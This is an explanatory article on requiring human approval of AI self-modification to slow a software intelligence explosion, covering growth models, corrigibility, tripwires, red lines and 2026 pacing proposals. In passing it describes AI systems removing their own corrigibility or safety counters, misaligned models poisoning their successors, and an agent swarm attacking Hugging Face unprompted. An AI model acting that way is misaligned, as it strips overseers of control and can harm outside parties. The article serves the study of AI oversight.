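# Human approval of AI self-modification as a way to slow a software intelligence explosion

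## How AI software could speed up its own progress, and what an approval requirement is

Human approval of AI self-modification is a proposed rule for developing artificial intelligence (AI). When an AI system devises a change to itself, its training or its successor, the change takes effect only after an authorised person approves it. The idea comes from research on keeping AI systems correctable, and it later gained a second use as a way to slow AI progress. If AI systems take over most of the research that improves AI, progress could accelerate sharply. Requiring a person to approve each improvement might hold the pace to one that people can follow. How well that could work depends on where the acceleration would come from.

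### The feedback loop

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the work of making AI systems better. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four steps: choosing research ideas, designing experiments (much of which is writing code and assembling data), running the experiments and analysing the results. AI R&D automation means that AI systems do some or all of this work. It ranges from a company asking a chatbot for hypotheses to teams of AI systems carrying out all four steps.

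*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, describes a feedback loop that fully automating AI R&D would complete. Each generation of AI can do more of the research tasks, and do them faster and better, which enlarges the research workforce. The larger workforce then produces better AI, and the cycle repeats. Chan, Winter and colleagues call this an intelligence explosion if it compresses years of advances into months or less. In a software intelligence explosion, better software alone drives the acceleration, without needing more or better chips.

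Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that the workforce could be equivalent to between 2 million and 200 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ. They base this on tokens, the words and pieces of words in which language models produce text. By their figures, OpenAI alone has the computing power to generate around 10 trillion tokens a day. They count about 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day, because models produced that many in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, and the range allows for a factor of ten in either direction.

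That estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's, which may not be true at first. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) considers the possibility that early systems might need thousands of seconds of "thinking" to match one second of an expert's. Ten million of them would then do the work of a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect efficiency improvements to lower the running cost soon afterwards, so they treat this as only delaying the large workforce.

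"Software" here covers the structure of the model, the training method, the data, the fine-tuning that follows the main training run, and the programs that let a model use tools or work alongside other models. When any of these improves, developers can use the better AI system to work on the next one almost as soon as it exists, whereas a better chip design typically has to go through years of manufacturing and construction. Some software work is still slow. A large training run can take three months or more, as Chan, Winter and colleagues note, although developers can also improve an existing model repeatedly without training a new one from scratch.

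A software loop needs no factory, which also matters for policy. Manufacturing slows a hardware loop whether or not anyone wants it slowed, and governments can count chips and data centres. Forethought points out that most proposals for governing AI rely on this, and that rapid software progress would leave measures based on computing power out of date. A software loop could run inside one company, on machines it already owns. Anyone who wants a slow step in that loop has to add one, and a human decision is an obvious candidate.

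### When the loop accelerates and when it fizzles

Researchers find the easy improvements early, so each further improvement takes more work. A loop therefore leads to an explosion only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

Forethought uses a toy model to show how progress depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than new ideas become harder to find. A fixed stock of hardware runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to halve the computing power that a researcher needs, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half months for the second. The workforce keeps growing, but progress fizzles because each doubling takes longer than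 the last.

Difficulty might instead rise more gently, with each doubling taking one and a half times as many papers as the one before: 2, then 3, then 4.5. The doublings would then take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1.1 months and so on, each three-quarters as long as the last. The endless series adds up to eight months, so the model, taken literally, implies infinite progress within that time. The boundary between the two cases is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, because twice the workforce then needs the same two months every time.

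Economists who study innovation have a standard equation for this contest, and most analyses of a software intelligence explosion use some version of it:

**growth rate of A = θ · L^λ · A^(−β)**

Here A is the level of AI software, meaning what it achieves on fixed hardware, and L is research effort by people or machines. The constant θ (theta) sets the overall speed. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much a larger workforce adds. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate of software, but at lower values the gain is smaller because researchers duplicate work or get in one another's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of the software level halves the growth rate that a workforce of a given size can produce.

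The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio of the exponents, λ/β. When λ = 1, r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, which counts all the work done since the field began. In the toy model, r is about 0.63 if each doubling of software needs three times as many papers as the last, and about 1.7 if it needs one and a half times as many.

The equation so far applies to any research field, including one staffed entirely by people. The loop begins when AI does all the research on fixed hardware, because L then grows with A. The simplest case is a gain in running efficiency. If each artificial researcher needs half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many. Gains in capability are harder to handle because they produce better researchers rather than more of them. Chan, Winter and colleagues get the same proportional relation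 for these gains by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in line with capability, though they note that this assumption may be questionable.

If A replaces L, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(−(λ−β)) times as long as the last. When λ = 1, β equals 1/r, and the ratio of successive doubling times becomes 2^(−(1−1/r)). At r = 1.5 this is 2^(−1/3), so each doubling takes about 79% as long as the one before.

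The table shows the formula's results for four values of r, assuming the first doubling takes one month. The rows for 0.7 and 3 match Forethought's worked examples.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, in days | Time to a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 135% | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | about 300 days |
| 1 | 100% | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | about 150 days |
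| 1.5 | 79% | 30, 24, 19, 15, 12 | about 100 days |
| 3 | 63% | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | about 74 days |

If r is below 1, progress slows down even though AI does all the work. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate, and if r is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as r stays above 1. Some published estimates of r are below 1 and others are above it.

A fizzle can still be fast for a while. The one in the top row includes a roughly 30-fold improvement in under a year. Eth and Davidson think this may be comparable to the current yearly improvement in leading systems from software, hardware and spending combined. It would also come when the systems could already do all AI research. Someone who wants time to react could therefore have reason to slow progress during that year, even without an explosion.

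The value of r determines whether each doubling is shorter than the last, but how much shorter depends on the difference λ − β. Chan, Winter and colleagues work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, where r is about 1.4 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. The same r with λ = 1 would give 82%. This small difference compounds and becomes large over ten doublings.

Nobody expects the infinite progress that the mathematics implies. Fixed hardware can only do so much, so r must eventually drop below 1, though nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then. In this simple form, the equation also omits the computing power that experiments use and the time that training takes. Economists have tested it against growth of a few per cent a year, which is far from the conditions of an intelligence explosion.

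### The approval requirement

The rule that might slow this loop comes from work on a different problem, keeping AI systems corrigible. A corrigible system is disposed to let its authorised overseers correct it, change it or shut it down. Self-modification puts that disposition at risk. A system that can rewrite its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a model's behaviour, can remove the disposition, deliberately or by accident. A successor that it builds may never have it. The rule therefore requires the system to get its overseers' consent before altering its weights, training, tools or successor.

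The list is long because a shorter one would leave loopholes. If the condition covered only weights, a system could tamper with the data used to train the next set of weights. It could also give itself access to new tools, which can change what it can do as much as retraining can, or build another system without changing itself.

An approval requirement applies this condition to the whole development process. An AI-made change to an AI system, its training or its successor takes effect only after an authorised human approves it. AI systems may still propose changes, write the code and run the tests. If one finds a training recipe that reaches the same performance with half the computing power, it can try the recipe on small models and write up the results. But the next full training run uses the recipe only if an authorised person agrees, and a lack of response counts as a refusal. The company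 can enforce this through access controls as well as through the system's own disposition. Access controls are needed because a rule that only a corrigible system would obey gives little protection against one that has stopped being corrigible.

The first purpose of the rule is to keep the system correctable, by letting people examine a change while they can still overrule the system. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that misaligned systems (ones whose aims differ from what their developers intended) could "poison" the development of their successors, and requiring approval gives people a chance to catch this. On this view, the time that approval takes is an unwanted side effect, so a reviewer who reaches the right answer in a minute is better than one who takes a week.

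If the purpose of an approval rule is delay, fast review is no longer an advantage, because the rule's success depends on how much it slows progress overall. A rule could do well at either delay or oversight and badly at the other. Careful, quick review might keep every successor correctable while barely affecting the growth rate. A mandatory month's wait, followed by a signature from someone who hadn't read the proposal, would slow progress but catch no problems.

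Versions of this second purpose already appear in the literature on software intelligence explosions. Forethought observes that steady exponential growth would require r to equal exactly 1, which seems very unlikely to happen by chance, but that human reactions might keep growth close to exponential anyway. People could put up barriers when progress felt too fast and remove them when it felt too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Policy could also aim for steady growth deliberately. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies commit to staying below some pace, for example five times the recent rate of software progress, unless they have precautions in place, such as outside sign-off on high-stakes decisions. Chan, Winter and colleagues ask policymakers to consider limits on how much capabilities can increase within a given period.

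These proposals are looser than a rule that blocks every AI-made change until someone approves it. A cap on the pace also directly limits how fast progress can go, whereas under an approval requirement the pace depends on how many decisions people make, how long each one takes and how much improvement each one allows.

### How far people are still involved

If AI research were fully automated, an approval requirement would put people back into a process that could run without them. People still direct AI research at the leading companies, but their share of the work is shrinking quickly on most of the measures the companies publish.

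Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that the company's AI model Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into its main codebase in May. According to The Decoder, that share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding tool in February 2025, and Anthropic says no AI system yet designs its own successor fully autonomously. The prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing says Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026, while engineers spent more of their time directing and reviewing, as Business Standard reported in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

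This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The prospectus does not define a "contribution", as Infobae noted in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), and it does not give the share of generated code that reaches production without human changes. The figure comes from the internal records of a company that sells a coding product, and no third party has verified them. More basically, the share of code Claude writes does not measure how much people direct the work. A person can decide what to build and reject the first three attempts while leaving all the typing to Claude.

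Anthropic's R&D automation index comes closer to measuring who is in charge of the work. The Chinese technology site IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then examined how staff and AI systems did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the result on a scale from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4 the AI "leads," meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was rated as collaboration or higher, and none as full autonomy.

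Claude was rating Claude, so the 26% figure may be too high. The rise from under 1% in six months is less doubtful, because generous grading alone probably doesn't explain it, provided that the graders applied the same standard throughout. "Leads" includes human supervision by definition, so people still supervise the quarter of the work rated AL4.

Other developers describe a similar arrangement in less detail. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", according to an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* The system carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also said it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would design one successor after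 another on their own. In March, Elon Musk had said that humans were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" on improvements to xAI's Grok models, and that full automation might come by the end of 2026 and no later than 2027. Musk has a reason to promote his company's record, and his forecast doesn't measure how much of the work people at xAI still do.

Newer documents from November 2026 do not change the picture of humans directing the research, but they suggest that the feedback loop has begun to affect its pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, as ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). On 10 November, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met a threshold in its own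 safety policy concerning AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. It based this determination on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. In a document from the day before, the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met the threshold, as Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

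AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, already have to wait for people in day-to-day work. *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, in Business Today, cites a company study that found Anthropic's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. That input includes instructions, decisions and feedback as well as approvals. The 80% figure does not measure how much human involvement slows research, because one person can run several agents and a project can continue while one of them waits.

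These pauses also do not amount to an approval requirement, because agents take many other actions that no person approves beforehand. According to IT之家, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. An automated monitor checked actions before they ran and blocked about one in 47,000. Another automated system reviewed completed work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to a human reviewer. Most of the billion decisions were presumably small steps in larger tasks. An approval requirement would need a person to approve every change to an AI system, its training or its successor, but not each of these steps. Anthropic's published counts do not separate such changes from other decisions.

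## The case that human approval buys time

The argument for using human approval to slow AI self-modification is that people don't speed up when software improves. AI systems can run faster and in greater numbers with each improvement, but someone who needs a week to read a proposal, check the test results and ask questions will still need about a week after the software has doubled five times. If every AI-made change has to wait for that person, each round of improvement will take at least as long as the person's decision. The time gained could be used to test new systems, do safety research and prepare laws and institutions. A company or a government could adopt the rule before anyone knows how fast progress will be, because the rule doesn't depend on a forecast.

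### A minimum time for each cycle

The claim that human speed is roughly fixed is most plausible for institutions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares politics with Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. In four years, Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. But his comparison concerns governments. Reviewers inside a company are quicker, and they can hire colleagues or use AI tools to read faster, so it is less safe to assume that their speed is fixed.

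Hiring more reviewers speeds up approval only up to a point. If each decision takes one reviewer a week, ten reviewers can decide on ten unrelated changes in a week. But if each generation of AI needs approval before it designs the next, ten generations need at least ten weeks, however many reviewers the company employs.

This minimum matters most when progress would otherwise accelerate. In the accelerating version of Forethought's toy model, the first doubling of software takes two months and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The first ten doublings take about seven and a half months, and infinitely many more would fit into the next two weeks. If a month-long review follows each doubling, and research pauses during the review, the first ten take about seventeen and a half months and each later one takes just over a month. Research keeps getting faster but the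 review doesn't, so growth stops accelerating and approaches a steady exponential rate.

Doubling every month is still a 4,000-fold gain in a year, much faster than a human pace. The example also depends heavily on progress stopping during review. AI systems that could work ahead while they waited would lose less time.

### What people would do with the time

Extra time is worth having only if people can use it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that they could not have used it well in 2023, when the first prominent proposals for a pause appeared. Models at that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.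 The Indian Express, in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, lists the work he has in mind: running AI companies' operations more reliably, aligning models with human values, understanding what happens inside them, and testing them for longer.

If he is right, the timing of a delay matters as well as its length. An approval requirement puts the pause after an improvement exists and before it helps produce the next one. Researchers can spend that time on the system they are worried about, rather than on a weaker one that may not share its problems.

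Anthropic provides one example of people making use of a delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company postponed the start of the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei says this let it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. That count comes from the company and doesn't show how serious the issues were or whether fixing them required the delay.

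A larger disagreement is over how much time the work needs. Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, if spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI doing some of the research. The United States' lead over China is also much shorter than the slowdown he thinks necessary, so he expects that slowdown to require an international agreement. Olle Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) is harsher. It compares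 AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where the sensible thing is to stop the car.

A shorter delay can still be useful despite both objections. Six weeks of security work can make a model harder to steal even if nobody solves alignment in that time. But someone who accepts Lifland's estimate can't treat an approval rule that adds a few months as a solution, and would want to know what comes after it.

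### Adopting the rule before the speed is known

Some published estimates of the returns to research effort imply that progress would accelerate, and others imply that it would fizzle out. If policymakers wait for economists to settle the question, the acceleration could begin before they act. Proponents of approval can argue that their rule doesn't depend on an estimate, because it would already be in place if progress turned out fast and would impose little burden if progress turned out slow, since reviewers would have few decisions to make.

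In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, make a similar argument for preparing to slow AI down. They say this should not be done lightly, since it could postpone new cures for diseases and abundant robotic labour. But they favour taking "low-regret" steps now, which would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated, so that the government has the option to slow AI down later.

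Their argument supports having a brake ready, but an approval requirement makes every change wait for human approval from the first day, even in years when nothing alarming happens. A version that took effect only when progress sped up would fit the argument better, and a design for one has existed since 2001.

### Controlled ascent

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) while at the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he was working on how to build AI that would reliably benefit people, which he called "Friendly". The paper considers what should happen if a system becomes capable of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid climb past human intelligence by rewriting its own code. When that becomes possible depends on how much computing power the system has and how good it is at rewriting itself, not on how far the programmers have got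 in making it Friendly. The system might therefore be capable of a hard takeoff before the programmers are ready for one. In that case, he suggests, they should ask it to hold off while they catch up, a delay he calls a "controlled ascent".

He meant the delay to be temporary. He thought an AI with sound goals might agree to wait, but could probably never justify a permanent delay, or a series of short ones that it came to see as an excuse for lost nerve. Once a Friendly AI was ready to guide humanity through the transition, he saw no good reason for it not to "race at maximum speed to superintelligence", provided that power corrupts only humans.

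For early systems he proposed an "improvements counter". Suppose a system normally makes 1,000 small improvements to itself a day, such as a better rule of thumb or a better setting. From time to time the programmers press a button to validate the changes so far. If 50,000 improvements pile up without validation, the system stops improving itself and alerts the programmers. If the count reaches 51,000 anyway, it saves its state and shuts down. The counter checks the total after every improvement, because a fast machine could improve itself a great deal in an hour.

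At the normal rate, the system would take 50 days to reach the limit. If the programmers went on holiday for two weeks, it would have made 14,000 improvements by their return and would still be running. If it had sped up sharply in their absence, they would find it stopped, pending their approval. The limit works even if nobody notices the acceleration, because the system stops unless people act to keep it going.

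An approval requirement is stricter than Yudkowsky's counter. His system lets tens of thousands of improvements take effect before the programmers look at them. Requiring approval in advance reduces that allowance to zero. The allowance is also why the counter ordinarily takes so little effort, since one button press at the end of the day is enough.

Yudkowsky called the counter a makeshift safeguard and listed its weaknesses. It counts improvements without measuring how good they are, so it would miss a takeoff driven by a few very good ones. A system that could read its own code might also remove the counter, perhaps mistaking it for a bug. He therefore wanted more capable systems to have their own reason to stop. They should expect that improving themselves too far without outside guidance could make them less Friendly, and so treat further improvement as undesirable until the programmers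 had caught up. Researchers now call a similar property corrigibility.

He later described a different hope. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, the desirable kind of AI changes itself only when it has a strong guarantee that the change will preserve its values, and the guarantee holds through a billion successive changes. No human approval process could keep up with that, since approving one change a second, day and night, would take more than 31 years. In a controlled ascent, by contrast, the programmers need the time because they don't have such a guarantee yet.

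### Tripwires and the Beijing red line

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses a related safeguard called a tripwire, an automatic test that shuts an AI system down if it detects signs of danger. Yudkowsky's counter is a tripwire for speed. A tripwire adds no delay until something sets it off, whereas an approval requirement stops progress until someone says yes. A tripwire can also miss any danger that its designers did not think to test for. An approval requirement puts the change in front of a person, though that person may miss the danger too.

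Chinese and Western scientists have since applied both ideas to international policy. A joint statement published by CHAI in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* recommends "red lines" that work like tripwires. If an AI system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately. The signatories also want developers of the most advanced models to convince regulators, during training and before deployment, that their systems will not cross the lines. This second demand is closer to approval because developers have to make their case before going ahead.

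The clearest statement of an approval rule is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came from a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. It holds that AI systems should be unable to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, as well as Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*.

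This is stronger than a rule in a company's procedures in two ways. The signatories want systems that are not *able* to improve themselves alone, which calls for technical barriers as well as permission. They also ask for human assistance, so approval alone would not be enough. It is unclear how much assistance they had in mind, so Anthropic's supervisors, who give a high-level instruction and watch while Claude does most of the task, might or might not qualify.

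The red line sets no minimum time for a decision. The signatories justified their list by the growing risks of misuse and loss of control as AI approaches or passes human intelligence, and they compared the cooperation they wanted to the efforts that helped avert nuclear war. An approval rule could slow AI down, but the signatories proposed it to keep people in control. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that senior Chinese officials responded with enthusiasm when the signatories presented the red lines to them, though enthusiasm falls short of a commitment to enforce them.

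### The calls of 2026 to slow down

Speed became the central concern in 2026, and this time the people raising it worked at the companies building the systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, called for the option to slow AI development. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warned that capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet had the tools to slow the whole field.

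The signatories asked the US government only to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. Zvi, a blogger who endorsed the letter, stressed that it asks for preparation, not a change of pace now. That probably helped it attract so many names, since people could sign without believing it was time to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

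Amodei went further in September, giving two reasons for companies to improve AI capabilities more slowly. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at helping to build the next generation. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

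Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to verify its safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. By pacing, Amodei means that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He explicitly said that it does not mean halting training or technical progress.

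On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and outlined legislation that includes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he explained that a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait considerably. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

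Of these proposals, the waiting period is closest to the minimum cycle time in the argument for approval. But older models can continue the research during the wait, and Lifland's modelling suggests that the 60-to-90-day version would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months. The waiting period also doesn't require anyone to approve a particular change, so the company may use the model once the period ends.

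The same legislation would let the government block the release, training or internal use of a frontier model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. This is a veto over whole models, so work proceeds unless an official steps in, whereas an approval requirement would hold back each change until a human approved it.

Someone can therefore call for setting the pace without calling for people to approve each change. Governments could slow the field by capping the computing power that companies use for AI research, which Lifland favours, without anyone reviewing AI-made improvements. A company could also have people approve every improvement without slowing down, if they decided quickly enough.

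### Approval as a check and approval as a delay

Yudkowsky's button shows how that could happen. Suppose, he writes, that the system is making 10,000 improvements an hour, and that the programmers are watching with interest but see no reason to slow it down. The system would take five hours without validation to reach the limit, so the programmers can keep it running at full speed by pressing the button every few hours. The button would then not slow the system at all, even though it is improving at 240 times its normal rate.

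The approval button worked as a check, because the programmers looked and would have stopped the system if they had seen a problem, but it failed as a way to gain time.

Proponents can reply that they want capabilities to advance no faster than people can make them safe, not delay for its own sake. Yudkowsky's trigger is self-improvement getting "out of phase" with outside guidance, and Amodei wants a pace at which "risk prevention has time to keep up". If reviewers learn to do an equally thorough job in half the time, it is safe to go faster and the rule should allow it. If they are faster only because they look less carefully, the check has failed and the remedy is to make them look properly. On this view, letting approval take as long as honest checking takes is better than setting an arbitrary number of days, because the delay adjusts to the state of safety work.

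This answer works well for dangers that a reviewer can find by examining the change, but it is weaker for the other things proponents hope to do with the time. A reviewer who reaches the right verdict in a minute doesn't help a legislature that needs a year to pass a law. Amodei counts public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down, and better testing software doesn't make deliberation faster. Approval alone therefore won't reliably give institutions the time they need.

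Proponents who want both delay and checking could add a minimum wait, so that a change takes effect only after an authorised person has approved it and, for example, 60 days have passed. The wait would apply no matter how quick the reviewers became. Amodei's legislation already separates the two in roughly this way, using a waiting period for delay and audits, evaluators and a government veto for checking.

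Lifland puts more trust in the delay. He supports the government's power to block dangerous models, but he expects officials' decisions to be contested whenever they use it, because the science of assessing AI risk is still poor. A waiting period avoids most of those arguments, since it is much easier to agree on whether 60 days have passed than on whether a model is safe. But the wait ends on the same day for a dangerous model as for a harmless one, whether or not anyone has used the time to examine it. A combined rule would hold each change until the waiting period had ended and a reviewer had approved it.

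## The case that other limits already set the pace

Waiting for approval slows AI progress only if nothing else is holding it up at the same time. AI research has several other limits. Experiments need scarce computing power, large training runs take about three months, good data may run short, AI does some of the work badly, and people have to tell it what to do. If one of these sets the pace, an approval rule might change very little. Most researchers who study these limits want to know whether an intelligence explosion can happen, but much of their evidence also bears on whether approval would slow one.

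### The critical path

The critical path of a project is the chain of steps that sets its total duration. Adding time to a step outside that chain delays the finish only if the step becomes long enough to join the chain.

Suppose a company's training run takes 90 days. During the run, AI systems spend 50 days on small experiments to work out a recipe for the next one, and reviewers then take 20 days to approve it. The recipe is approved on day 70, but the chips are busy until day 90, so the review adds no delay. If the reviewers took 50 days instead, they would finish on day 100 and delay the next run by 10 days.

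If the reviewers examine the finished model before it may help with any research, their 20 days come after the 90 days of training. The cycle then takes 110 days if no useful work can go on during the review, so the review adds its full length even though training takes more than four times as long.

For approval to add no delay, it must therefore run at the same time as a slower step. If approval must come after the slow step, it still adds its full delay, though that delay is a smaller share of the total time, about 18% in this example.

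Whether people can do their review during training depends on what they are approving. They can read a proposed training recipe or a change to a coding tool while an earlier model trains. They can fully test a new model only after its training ends, although they can test intermediate versions before then.

### Compute for experiments

AI researchers test many of their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. A million artificial researchers with a fixed stock of chips may soon have more ideas than they can test. This limit would matter less if they could think their way around large experiments, either by picking out the promising ideas in advance or by finding ways to test them on tiny models. But every good idea might eventually need a large, expensive test.

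Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, more research labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output however plentiful the other becomes.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) adds research compute to the standard growth equation for AI software. When σ is above 1, an explosion requires the usual condition that returns to research effort exceed 1. When σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, so growth can explode only if each discovery makes the next one easier to find. In that case, a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

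They estimate σ from the way companies responded to prices. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies can easily replace labour with compute, they should have bought much more compute per employee as this happened. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek and fitted this equation:

**ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/p)**

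K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. A 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute goes with a σ% rise in compute per employee. The estimate of σ was 2.58, which would make it easy to substitute labour and compute for each other.

Whitfill and Wu's alternative version counts experiments instead of raw compute. Testing an idea at a realistic scale takes more compute as the best models grow, so they divide a company's research compute by the compute in its main training runs to get the number of full-scale experiments it could run. In this version, they estimate σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

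The answers differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a full-scale experiment rose. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training run grows a thousandfold, a full-scale experiment costs a hundred times more. In the companies' data, compute became cheaper relative to wages and took a growing share of spending, as it would if companies were using it to replace labour. Full-scale experiments also took a growing share, but they became more expensive relative to wages. When companies spend a larger share on something as its price rises, it is usually because they can't do without it.

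The raw-compute version uses better data. The evidence for the other version is that adding the size of training runs to the equation completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if the raw-compute version were correct.

The data on research compute are the weakest part. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption holds the number of full-scale experiments constant, but the alternative version depends on how that number varied. It also puts nearly the same quantity on both sides of the equation, which probably helps explain why that version fits the data so closely. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio has changed much. The raw-compute estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58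 to 0.89, slightly below the dividing line, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

Even the ratio for 2024 is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs took 10%. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research and training, but nobody outside the companies can tell.

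More research could also make compute less of a constraint over time, even with no new chips. Chan and colleagues point out that developers can already extrapolate some results from very small models to much larger ones. Automated researchers might get better at this.

If σ is near zero, proposals will queue for chips anyway, and people can review them while they wait. If it is 2.58, a shortage of chips won't slow progress for long, and approval could become the slowest step. The case that compute makes approval redundant therefore depends on the near-zero estimate, which has the poorer data.

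### Training runs and data

If each new generation needs a full three-month training run and the runs can't overlap, a company can produce at most about four generations a year. That schedule leaves plenty of time to review proposals.

That time would shrink if training became faster. Suppose better methods cut the 90-day run to 30 days and the 50 days of experiments to 15. The 20-day review, which used to finish with 20 days to spare, would finish five days late. Chan and colleagues note that more efficient training lets a system reach a given level of capability with less training, though they have no direct evidence on how far this can go. Developers can also keep improving a model after its main run. If they update it every week, there is no three-month run during which a 20-day review of each update could take place.

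Data limits progress in some fields more than in others. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028, and people may struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems that outperform them. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly got round this by having models learn from which of their own attempts succeed. The method suits AI research, since an AI agent can change some training code, run it and measure whether the result improved. In biology, the equivalent check may need a slow and costly laboratory experiment.

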